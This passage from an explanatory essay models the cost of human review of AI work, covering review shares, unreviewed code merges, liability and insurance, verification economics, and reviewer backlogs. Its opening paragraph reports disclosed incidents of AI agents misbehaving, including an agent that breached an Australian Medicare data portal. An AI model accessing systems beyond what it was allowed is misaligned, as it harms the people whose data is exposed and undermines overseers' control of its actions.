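Published incidents suggest that such losses are possible. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". These cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because nobody outside the company knows how many tasks its agents carried out or how many incidents went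 unnoticed. But they show that agents can cause harm quite unlike an ordinary faulty result, and that the reaction can be larger than the direct damage.

Reviewing finished work would not have prevented a breach like that, because the damage happens while the AI worker is still running. For such faults $d$ is zero, so no check of the result is worth paying for. A firm has to reduce $L$ instead by limiting what an AI worker can do, for example by giving it a copy of a database or capping its spending. An AI worker that can't pay out more than $50 may not need a supervisor for each payment.

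### What long tasks cost

Longer tasks fail more often and usually take longer to review. A cost model posted on an online forum in February 2026 combines both effects. It uses Hamilton's curve for the success rate, with $\kappa$ = 0.7, and assumes that an AI worker retries a task until a person confirms that it has succeeded. If the AI worker costs $c$ for each hour a person would need, the person costs $w$ per hour, and review takes a share $g$ of the person's time for the task, then

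$$\frac{\text{cost of AI work}}{\text{cost of human work}} = \frac{c/w + g}{p}$$

In the model, the AI takes 80 steps for each hour of human work, at $0.22 a step, so $c$ is $17.60. Skilled staff cost $150 an hour including overheads, and review takes 20% of the time a person would need to do the task, so review costs $30 per hour of human work. One reviewed attempt therefore costs 32% as much as having a person do the task, and AI work is cheaper only if it succeeds more than 32% of the time.

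The model's original estimates used a time horizon of five hours, which was near the top of the range at the time.

| Length of task | Success rate | Attempts per success | Running costs | Review | Total | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 38% | 2.6 | $369 | $629 | $998 | $1,200 |
| 40 hours | 5% | 19.5 | $13,744 | $23,427 | $37,172 | $6,000 |

Review makes up 63% of the total cost in both rows. The model gives a range of 45% to 70% for plausible inputs, but the upper end is too low. At $0.10 a step, review is 79% of the total under the model's formula, because cheaper chips reduce only the non-review costs.

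Even with free chips, AI work can cost more than human work if too many attempts fail. If each review costs 20% as much as having a human do the task, this happens whenever the success rate is below 20%, because the firm then pays for more than five reviews per success. The next table gives the time horizon at which review alone costs as much as a human worker. The last column assumes that review takes four hours regardless of the task's length.

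| Length of task | 10% review | 20% review | 30% review | Four hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 7 hours | 12 hours | 18 hours | 7 hours |
| Two weeks (80 hours) | 14 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours | 10 hours |
| One month (160 hours) | 29 hours | 48 hours | 73 hours | 15 hours |

The 27-hour horizon that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November would exceed the 20% thresholds for week-long and two-week tasks, but not for month-long tasks. Including running costs raises the thresholds to about 19 hours for week-long tasks, 39 for two-week tasks and 78 for month-long tasks. Week-long tasks would then cost 79% as much as human work, two-week tasks 1.4 times as much, and month-long tasks 3.5 times as much.

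Those comparisons depend heavily on the true horizon, which ErnestScribbler estimates could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At 12 hours, review alone would cost about as much as a human worker on a week-long task, while at 62 hours even month-long tasks would meet the 20% threshold for review.

The 27-hour figure also comes from tasks with checkable answers, for which a program can do much of the reviewing. The model's 20% figure for review applies to work that a person has to judge, and AI models do worse at that work. In METR's update, they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America. A firm therefore can't assume that AI workers would manage 27-hour tasks in strategy or law, but for many programming tasks, review can take far less effort than the model assumes.

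### Fixed review shares and worthless failures

The model's thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that review takes a fixed share of the task's length. An earlier version capped oversight at four hours, which lowers the threshold for a month-long task from 48 hours to 15, well within reach of present models on checkable work. Four hours may be enough to run a program through a good set of tests. Reviewing a month of legal research would take much longer, and the share could even rise with the task's length if the reviewer has to see how all the parts fit together.

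The model also assumes that every failure takes a full review, although a reviewer can reject an obviously broken result in minutes. Suppose the AI worker succeeds one time in five and rejecting a failure takes a quarter as long as confirming a success. The firm then needs the equivalent of two full reviews per success instead of five. This saving doesn't apply to subtle failures.

A firm also doesn't have to keep retrying. In the week-long example with a five-hour horizon, it could let the AI worker try once and then give the task to a person. Even if the failed attempt were worthless, this would cost 1.27 times as much as using a person from the start, compared with 6.2 times for retrying until success. The METR changes that passed their tests took about a third of the original task's time to repair. If a failed week of AI work were as easy to repair, trying once and repairing would cost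 63% as much as human work.

That last figure is almost certainly too optimistic for a long project, because METR's tasks took people little more than an hour. If a month's work rests on a misunderstanding from the first day, little of it may be usable. But even a modest saving from failed work changes the result. If an AI attempt and its review cost 32% of what a person would charge, they pay for themselves by saving that person a third of the work.

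The model also assumes that reviewers catch every fault, which favours AI workers. It therefore compares perfectly reviewed AI work with perfect human work. If reviewers miss 30% of the faults, this adds $0.3(1-p)L$ to the cost of each attempt, which could easily exceed all the other costs when most attempts fail.

### Code that people merge without review

Software projects offer the best evidence on using unreviewed AI work, because their histories are public. *Who Finishes the Job?*, a study of fixes made after AI agents' code was merged, cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found a similar pattern in projects with both human and AI contributors. There, 71% of agents' pull requests had a recorded review, but 58% of those were reviewed only by AI, so only about 30% of agents' pull requests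 had a recorded human review.

People may look at a change without leaving a comment, so these figures overstate how much code nobody has seen. But some of the recorded human reviews were not independent checks, since about a quarter of people's review comments on agents' code were commands to an agent. AI reviewers were also the only reviewers for 53% of the reviewed pull requests that people had written, so relying on AI review alone isn't limited to AI code.

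*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found a shift towards more review, which has closed the gap between agents' code and human code. The share of agents' merged pull requests without any human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 12% in February 2026, compared with 14% for human code. But these figures count a review by the developer who ran the agent as human review. In the average project, that developer was the only human in the discussion for 40% of agents' changes, compared with 22% for human changes.

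Developers also appear to choose which changes to review. In projects that merged some changes without review, 69% of agents' changes to tests went unreviewed, compared with 41% of reorganisations of existing code and 25% of bug fixes. The break-even formula predicts this if developers think a faulty test does little harm. But if nobody reviews later changes because they passed a weak test, faults in those changes can get through, so the test may do much more harm than it appears to.

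There is little evidence on how much loss unreviewed code causes. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites an analysis by Rahman and Shihab, in which developers changed agents' code less often than human code, but a larger share of the changes to agents' code corrected faults. Neither finding measures the loss per error. Reviewing AI code seems to take more effort. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations, in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code. If each round takes the same time, the loss per error at which review becomes worthwhile rises by nearly the same percentage.

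### Customer service and quality control

Customer service suits unreviewed AI work because most questions are simple and most mistakes do little harm. Advisers at the cosmetics company L'Oréal used to spend ten minutes clicking through about 15 screens to issue a discount code, and now they type a prompt. Time per case has fallen by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026), so an adviser who still handles every case could take on at most 2.8 times as many. IBM has gone further, with an AI agent that answers 94% of its employees' personnel questions, according to Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026). If people answer only the other 6%, the same staff could support nearly 17 times as many questions. However, the 94% figure doesn't measure how many of the answers were right, and IBM is tripling its graduate hiring.

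Other firms are rehiring after the AI systems that replaced their workers fell short, including the payments company Klarna, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026). TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* reports that, in some studies, roughly a third of the companies that tried to replace workers with AI have rehired some of them or regretted the decision.

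Ford reversed its automation of the checking itself. It had given automated systems much of its quality control and let experienced engineers go, but in June 2026 it put 350 engineers back on quality, Illingworth reports. A Ford vice president said the company had mistakenly thought that AI and its existing design requirements would be enough to produce a high-quality product. A faulty part can lead to a recall of every car that contains it, so Ford loses far more per error than a company whose chatbot misplaces an order. Ford also came top among mainstream brands in an industry quality survey that month, but the engineers had returned too recently to have caused that result.

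The reversals are evidence that some firms misjudge the cost of AI errors at first. They don't show that unchecked AI work usually loses money, since most firms in those studies neither rehired people nor regretted their decision. Some of those firms may have kept a bad system because nobody measured its faults. Firms that do rehire people may want them for work other than checking.

### Law, liability and insurance

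The law can raise the loss per error, or it can require human oversight even when the calculation favors using unchecked work. The European Union's AI Act does some of both for high-risk systems, which include many used in hiring and credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* sets out the rules, which require developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own automation bias, override its output, and stop it safely.

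For most systems, the article doesn't require anyone to check each result. Oversight only has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and how people use it, so a company might comply with one person who watches many AI workers and can stop them. Remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, is an exception. At least two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exemptions for the police and border control. Where this rule applies, the number of qualified people limits how many identifications can be acted on, even if more chips are available.

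None of these rules applies yet. They start on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the act's Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The EU postponed them in 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The first standard for high-risk systems came out only in October 2026. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the changes were more cosmetic than real and mainly gave companies more time. Companies that put off hiring supervisors until the rules apply can now wait over a year longer.

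From 1 January 2027, California will instead require businesses with more than $500 million in revenue to connect customers to a person within 15 minutes of a request, or book a call back. Violations can cost up to $5,000 each, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The law requires a good-faith effort to do this, and companies must also tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026).

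The law ties staff numbers to the number of conversations, even though it doesn't require anyone to review the chatbot's answers. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations an hour, 5% of customers ask for a person, and each call takes six minutes. The company needs at least 50 people on the phones, and with ten times as many conversations it would need 500. It can reduce the number of people it needs only by giving customers fewer reasons to ask for one.

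Ordinary liability raises $L$, the average cost per error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer about a discounted fare and awarded the passenger about C$650 in damages. If one wrong answer in a hundred led to such a claim, $L$ would rise by C$6.50 plus legal expenses, which still wouldn't justify having a person read every reply. The same rule could make checking essential for an AI worker that gives tax advice to large companies.

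Insurance replaces a rare, large loss with a regular premium. In the earlier example, with a $10 million loss once in 100,000 results, a firm that uses 10,000 results a year would pay at least $1 million a year for full cover, or $100 per result. If the insurer charged 70% less to firms that check their work, a $20 check would save $70 in premiums. If it charged everyone the same, an insured firm would have little reason to check. Insurers may find the premium hard to set, because they have few past claims to go on and a single flaw in a popular model could cause losses for many customers at once.

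### When others pay for the faults

A firm compares the price of a check with its own losses, not with everyone's. If it bears only a share $b$ of each loss, it will skip the check whenever

$$bL < R + \frac{v}{(1-p)\,d}$$

The original $20 check breaks even when a fault costs the firm about $580. If each fault does $2,000 of damage and the firm bears 20% of that, it loses $400 per fault and saves money by skipping the check. But the check would prevent an average of about $70 of damage per result, so skipping it for 10,000 results would cause about $500,000 more harm than the checks would have cost. For checking to save the firm money, the law or the market would have to make it bear at least 29% of the damage.

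Customers can impose some of that cost by leaving. The forum model includes a simulation of two firms that sell AI work on two-week tasks, one with human review and one without. Skipping review raises profit per task from about $3,300 to $8,500, even though two-thirds of the unchecked results are faulty. But with ten tasks per client each month, 98% of clients notice at least one fault every month. If 10% of those leave, the firm that checks earns more per month from about the seventh month, and has earned more in total by about the fifteenth. If 30% leave, it has earned more in total after about seven months.

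These figures aren't calibrated to real firms, and clients would leave much more slowly if only 5% of the results were faulty. The mechanism also works only if clients notice the faults and buy often. It barely protects someone who buys one engineering design a decade, and it doesn't protect a person whose loan application an AI worker wrongly rejects, because the lender is the customer. Similarly, the Australians whose health insurance portal the agent breached had no contract with OpenAI that they could cancel.

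Contracts between businesses can shift the cost back, but they can also create new problems. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, no longer charges for conversations that a person has to finish. This gives Zendesk a reason to improve its AI, but also a reason to have it hand over too few difficult cases, because the company earns nothing from the ones it hands over.

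Sometimes the person who skips the check passes on the work of checking to others, rather than the loss. A contributor to an open-source project can have an AI worker write a change in minutes and submit it unread, leaving volunteer maintainers to review it. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* describes a widespread concern about such low-quality contributions. The contributor saves the effort of checking, $v$, and the maintainers spend it instead, often more than once if several people send faulty versions of the same fix.

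The same thing happens inside companies. An employee whose manager counts completed tasks gains from passing on AI work unread, while a colleague who relies on that work spends an afternoon finding out what went wrong. The company has a good reason to want the work checked because it bears the whole loss, but the employee who decides whether to check it doesn't have that reason.

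## How large a supervised AI workforce could become

An AI workforce could still be very large if people had to supervise its work. Suppose 100 million office workers, about a tenth of the world's total, each supervised six AI workers, which matches the ratio of agent hours to employee hours at Anthropic. Together they would keep 600 million AI workers busy during office hours.

If the same work were spread over nights and weekends, it would need chips for about 143 million AI workers at once. Today's chips could run perhaps 40 to 100 million, so chips are the tighter limit in this example. If the supply of chips grows 3.4-fold a year, as Epoch AI projects, there will be enough in about a year. Supervision would then be the limit, unless each person could supervise more than six AI workers by then.

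### The hours that people cannot delegate

Adding 600 million AI workers to 100 million people would multiply output by less than seven, because people would still have to do some of the work, such as meeting clients, signing accounts or deciding what to build. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described the same problem in computing. Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them, so the rest of the program limits the total gain.

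To apply Amdahl's law to office work, let $u$ be the share of the original human hours that people can't delegate, and let $k$ be the number of delegated hours that one hour of supervision replaces. Output per person then rises by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{u + (1-u)/k}$$

| Hours of work replaced by one hour of supervision | 30% undelegated | 10% undelegated | 1% undelegated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.4 times | 4.0 times | 5.7 times |
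| 20 | 3.0 times | 6.9 times | 16.8 times |
| 100 | 3.3 times | 9.2 times | 50 times |
| Unlimited | 3.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |

If people must still work 10% of the original hours themselves, output per person could rise at most tenfold, even if AI workers needed no supervision. If each hour of supervision replaces six hours of work, output per person would rise fourfold. People would then spend 40% of their day on work they couldn't delegate, up from 10%, and the other 60% on supervision. The 100 million office workers would therefore supervise 360 million AI workers instead of 600 million.

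A tenfold rise would still be enormous. Spread over 20 years, it would mean growth of 12% a year. US output per hour grew by roughly 3% a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, according to the economist Carl Benedikt Frey in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026).

Nobody has measured the undelegated share for the whole economy, and small differences in it greatly change the possible speedup. *The Novelty Bottleneck* uses 10% to explain a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could compress a century of progress in biology into five to ten years. If 90% of scientific labour is routine and the rest is a chain of insights that scientists must reach one after another, research can go at most ten times as fast. A century of progress would then take at least ten years. Finishing in five would require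 an undelegated share of at most 5%.

The share can also change if firms redesign what they sell. A software company that spends weeks in meetings with each client could offer a standard product instead, which would cut the human hours per sale and raise the ceiling on AI workers. The opposite could happen in fields such as teaching or care if customers used their higher incomes to buy more time with people.

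### A model based on the cost of checking

The February 2026 paper by Catalini, Hui and Wu, *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, tries to derive how much AI labour an economy can use from the cost of verifying it. In its simplest version, the model arranges all tasks from 0 to 1 by how hard they are to automate. The cost to automate task $i$ is

$$c_A(i) = \frac{i}{K}$$

where $K$ stands for computing power combined with accumulated knowledge. As $K$ grows, AI workers get cheaper at every task. The cost to verify a result depends on people instead:

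$$c_H(i) = \frac{w\,t_{fb}(i)}{X}$$

Here $w$ is the checker's wage, $X$ is the checker's experience, and $t_{fb}$ is the feedback delay, the time it takes to learn the truth about a result.

At a wage of $100 an hour, verifying a result whose faults show up within two hours costs $200 if the checker has one unit of experience and $100 if the checker has two. Verifying a business plan that takes three working years to succeed or fail costs $600,000 with the less experienced checker, even if reading the plan takes an afternoon. The model's cost covers the whole delay because the checker is responsible for any mistake that stays hidden during that time.

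Firms automate a task when $c_A$ is below the wage. They can afford to verify it when $c_H$ is below their verification budget, the most they are willing to pay for a check. The verifiable share, $s_v$, is the share of tasks that meet both conditions, and the model applies it to hours of AI work as well. Measurable labour, the labour available for tasks whose results can be put into numbers, is then

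$$L_m = T_m + s_v L_a$$

where $T_m$ is human time on such tasks and $L_a$ is AI labour. With 100 human hours, 1,000 AI hours and a verifiable share of 30%, measurable labour is 400 hours. The other 700 AI hours add nothing to output. To the extent that they have drifted from what people wanted, they also use up capital.

This equation doesn't put a strict cap on the value of AI work, although Catalini and colleagues conclude that society's capacity to verify does. If AI labour grows to 10,000 hours and the verifiable share stays at 30%, measurable labour grows to 3,100 hours. The model then combines measurable labour with human judgment in a formula where more of one can always partly make up for a shortage of the other. If both have equal weight, ten times as much measurable labour multiplies the combined total by 3.2. Output therefore keeps growing as the supply of AI workers grows, but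 more slowly.

A cap appears only if the verifiable share falls as AI labour grows. If supervisors can check only 300 hours of AI work, the supervision limit holds $s_v L_a$ at 300 however many chips the economy has. Catalini and colleagues say that checking can't keep pace with AI labour when they discuss extensions to their model, but their formula for the verifiable share includes the price of a check and not the number of hours checkers have.

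Several other conclusions follow from the model's assumptions. It takes wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given. If computing power grows without end, AI workers eventually become cheaper than people for every task. The model also counts any check a machine can do, such as running a test, as work rather than verification. This leaves people, by definition, with the checking that machines can't do, so the continued scarcity of verification is unsurprising.

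In Catalini and colleagues' model, computing power makes AI checks almost free, which would remove the bottleneck, but the rate at which AI workers drift from human intentions is then multiplied by a penalty for shared errors. Their warning about AI reviewers depends on the size of this one penalty, which they assume is much greater than one but don't estimate. Measured correlations between AI judges confirm that they share errors, but don't show how large the penalty should be.

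### A model based on the number of decisions

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, published in March 2026, Jacky Liang counts decisions instead of costs. A task consists of $E$ decisions. For a share $\nu$ of them, the AI worker can't guess what the person wants, so the person has to say. The person also spends $c_v$ per decision on checking, $c_c$ on correcting errors and $c_d$ on dividing up the work. Total human effort is therefore

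$$H = (\nu + c_v + c_c + c_d)\,E$$

A task twice as large takes twice the human effort. Better models lower the four numbers in the bracket, but effort stays proportional to the size of the task until all four reach zero. Effort then drops to a constant, because the person only has to state the goal once. In Liang's simulations, an ordinary agent needed 0.84 units of human effort per decision when 30% of decisions were new to it, while a much more capable agent needed 0.36. Neither figure depended much on the size of the task. Liang acknowledges that the simulations illustrate the model but don't prove it.

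The model depends on five assumptions, some of which matter more than others.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Decisions are independent of one another | One broad instruction can settle many decisions, so effort may grow more slowly than the task |
| Each decision is either new or routine, and the proportion is fixed | The jump to constant effort becomes less sharp, but effort stays proportional until then |
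| Checking takes effort in proportion to output | Tests or proofs can make checking effort constant, but people still have to say what they want |
| People know what they want, and AI workers carry it out | People who work out what they want along the way have to stay involved, while an AI that sets its own goals needs no instructions |
| The AI worker doesn't learn during the task | The effort of giving instructions may grow only with the logarithm of the task's size |

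Liang thinks learning during a task is the most likely way for the result to fail, although no current system learns in the way this would require. Suppose an AI worker needs an instruction whenever a decision is new to it, and the chance of this is 1 for the first decision, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. A task with 1,000 decisions would then need about 7.5 instructions, and one with 10,000 would need only 9.8. If the chance instead stayed at 10%, the first task would need 100 instructions and the second 1,000.

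The assumption about checking is already false for uniform batches that a firm can judge by a sample, but it is much more realistic for a single large piece of software whose parts all differ.

Even if every assumption holds, the model doesn't determine how many AI workers an economy could use. Effort proportional to task size means a constant supervision load per decision, which could be tiny. If a person needs one unit of effort per decision when working alone and 0.01 when directing AI workers, the same person can complete tasks a hundred times as large. Better AI could also halve the effort per decision every year. Liang's result rules out gradually eliminating human effort on a single task, but the number of tasks each person can handle could still grow rapidly.

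Liang's calculation for teams suggests one way this could happen. Under assumed figures for the effort of coordination, the best team size for a large project falls from 100 people to 18 when AI makes each person ten times as productive. The project finishes only 45% sooner, because each person's larger output takes more effort to fit together. But it uses about a tenth of the human time, so the same 100 people could complete far more projects in a year.

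### Where the supervisors would come from

Even with 100 million supervisors in total, some fields would have too few, since most office workers can't check a structural design or a brain scan. But when AI takes over a profession's work, the people in that profession already know what good work looks like. If AI workers did the bookkeeping, bookkeepers could spend their time checking the results instead of making entries. At a load of 0.1, 1,000 bookkeepers could supervise 10,000 AI workers, enough for ten times the old output if each AI worker did as much as a person. If only the most experienced third of the bookkeepers could do the checking, the limit would be about 3,300 AI workers.

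Firms can also retrain people for the stages where work piles up. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Mert Demirer, an MIT economist, suggests software companies move developers to merging, releasing and maintaining software, or hire people for those jobs. Retraining is quickest when people already have the knowledge the new job needs, so a developer can learn a release process much faster than a bookkeeper can learn to check a drug trial.

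Scarce experts may become more expensive as AI output grows. Catalini and colleagues consider the case where experience raises checkers' pay more than their speed. If checkers with four times the experience work four times as fast but earn eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Experienced checkers would then work mainly where mistakes are expensive, such as healthcare and finance, and might cluster in a few large firms that guarantee AI results. The core of the model assumes fixed pay, so more experience always makes checking cheaper in it.

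The supply could also shrink over time. People learn to judge work partly by doing it, and AI workers are taking over the simpler tasks that used to train beginners. Catalini and colleagues call this the missing junior loop. In their model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate $\delta$:

$$\frac{dX}{dt} = T_m + T_{sim} - \delta X$$

Here $T_{sim}$ is time spent on simulated practice. Experience eventually settles at $(T_m + T_{sim})/\delta$. If automation cut practice by 60% and nothing replaced it, experience would eventually fall by 60% and, if pay stayed the same, each check would cost 2.5 times as much.

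That decline could be slow. The paper doesn't estimate $\delta$, but if retirement and forgetting removed 5% of a profession's experience each year, experience would be only 13% lower after five years, and half of the full decline would take 14 years. The missing junior loop is therefore a weak reason to expect a shortage of supervisors this decade, but a serious one in fields where people still have to check AI work in the 2040s.

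One early sign is that employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%, according to research cited in the paper and reported by Murray in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify*. This figure measures employment rather than skill, so it is weak evidence of how well today's beginners will later judge AI work.

Frey also worries that firms hiring fewer junior lawyers and analysts will lose the expertise they need to check AI. Social Europe gives the example of a court motion by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell that contained invented citations, which opposing lawyers caught. But the firm had many experienced lawyers, so the case is better evidence of careless checking than of missing expertise.

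AI might also train beginners faster. The researcher Frank Nagle, quoted by MIT Sloan, calls replacing junior staff with AI a "profound strategic error" because AI can help them build skills and take on more responsibility sooner. But *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) cites evidence that people who learn programming with AI may acquire less skill than those who learn without it. Beginners may work faster with AI without learning to spot its mistakes.

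Simulated practice could replace some of the lost experience, much as flight simulators let pilots rehearse rare emergencies. But Catalini and colleagues point out that if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, AI can learn the task from it too. Experts' corrections also become training data for later models, which reduces the need for those experts. This may be bad for the experts, but it eases the limit that human oversight places on the number of AI workers.

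### More code than finished software

Cases in which AI output grew faster than finished products can help test these models. Unfinished work can pile up because supervisors are scarce, because nobody wants the work, or because another step is slow. If supervisors are the limit, adding reviewers should raise the final output.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. The table shows the separate effect of each type of tool 21 to 30 weeks after adoption.

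| Stage | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer | Autonomous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured |

Together, the tools raised commits by about 180% but releases by only 30%. These figures aren't quite comparable, because only the first includes autonomous agents. The study didn't estimate those agents' effect on releases because they can't publish releases themselves. Without them, commits rose by about 140%, still far more than releases. Among users of individual agents, only those who adopted Claude Code published clearly more releases.

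Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a very poor replacement for human effort later on. In Catalini and colleagues' formula the elasticity is 1, so gains can grow without limit. With an elasticity of 0.25 and the estimated weight of 75% on the earlier stage, even unlimited code can raise the output of the next stage only by a factor of

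$$(1-0.75)^{\frac{0.25}{0.25-1}} \approx 1.59$$

Applying the same calculation to all five stages after writing code gives a maximum rise in releases of about 9%, close to the 10% measured for autocomplete. Faster typing could therefore hardly have raised releases any further. The agents did better because they also helped with later stages. These limits assume that developers don't move time from writing code to reviewing it, though many could.

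The model can't show that review limits releases, because it assumes that AI output is useless until a person reviews it. Projects may also publish larger releases rather than more releases, or follow a fixed schedule. Two tools without AI showed some of the same weakening between stages, though their effects were much smaller.

App store figures suggest that lack of demand is part of the explanation. The number of new apps on Apple's store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in early 2025 to about 100,000 by April 2026, so review and testing didn't prevent their release. But the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months didn't increase, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. More reviewers might improve some of these apps, but users still wouldn't have more time to try them.

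Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the new apps are poor or whether people have trouble finding the good ones. Better testing might help if the problem is poor quality, but the stores would need better search and recommendations if the problem is finding good apps. Either way, the extra apps have not yet led people to use more new software.

### Queues of software flaws and research papers

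Anthropic's search for software flaws provides stronger evidence of a shortage of reviewers. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations a model unusually good at hacking so that they can secure their software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects itself. By October it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says the company is "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate" the findings.

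By 2 November the total had reached 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026). They had examined 1,368 since 26 August, or about 20 a day, while the models were adding more than 200 a day. At that pace, clearing the existing queue would take over four years even if the models found nothing more, so extra reviewers would confirm more flaws.

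Confirming flaws faster wouldn't necessarily get many more of them fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security company, reports that only 217 flaws were marked as fixed, 15 more than in early September. Thousands of others had been reported, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). A maintainer has to understand each flaw, change the code, test the change and release a new version. Without more people to do this work, flaws that Anthropic confirmed faster would just wait for maintainers instead.

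The count of fixes is probably too low. Anthropic updates its ledger only occasionally, and VulnCheck found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to the company, twice the number marked as fixed. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes that the ledger also omits flaws that Glasswing's partners repair in their own software. The true backlog may therefore be smaller than the ledger shows, but the missing fixes don't account for the slow pace of Anthropic's own reviews.

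Some reports may not be worth a maintainer's time. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner about curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, the project decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, rated six as minor, and had yet to decide on nine. Anthropic now offers free scans to projects that sign up, which VulnCheck says shifts the work of validating reports to maintainers. That would save Anthropic's reviewers time without reducing the total human effort.

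Submissions of research papers are rising too. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before formal review, has limited each submitter to two papers a month since 1 October 2026. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), calls the cap a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". Submissions rose again to 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

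The cap limits how much work each person can send the moderators, but it can't slow submissions from researchers who post only a few papers a year. More moderators could process more papers, but they mainly decide whether a paper suits the site, so readers would still have to work out which results are right. If researchers don't have more time to read, a larger share of the papers will go unread, just as many new apps go unused.

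### Can better models remove the limit?

Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as AI tools take over later stages of software production. Patel's forecast that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030 implies a similar narrowing in many other jobs. If that happens, output could grow modestly for years and then very fast as the last human steps disappear. Reducing the undelegated share of work from 30% to 10% raises Amdahl's ceiling from 3.3 to 10, while reducing it from 3% to 1% raises the ceiling from 33 to 100.

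In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect the speed of AI's effects to depend more on how people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They call AI transformative, think its capabilities will keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect of AI automating AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, and call for institutional reform. If they are right, a hospital with plenty of supervisors would still need new procedures, staff training and agreements about liability before it could use many AI workers.

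Frey similarly argues that courts, insurers and professional bodies change more slowly than new models are released. A better model can reduce the checking that a legal memo needs, but a court may still require a lawyer to certify it. Even if the memo is perfect, the lawyer must do that work until the court changes its rules.

If capability is the main limit, output should rise soon after a better model arrives, while organisational limits would delay the gain. Demirer and colleagues followed developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its launch. Its effect on their commits fell and then levelled off under two versions of the underlying model, but rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late 2025. Early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same during the study, saw no such rise. This is good evidence that better models quickly increase the amount of code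 people write. But developers can switch models without their company changing how it reviews or sells software, and the study doesn't show a similar jump in releases.
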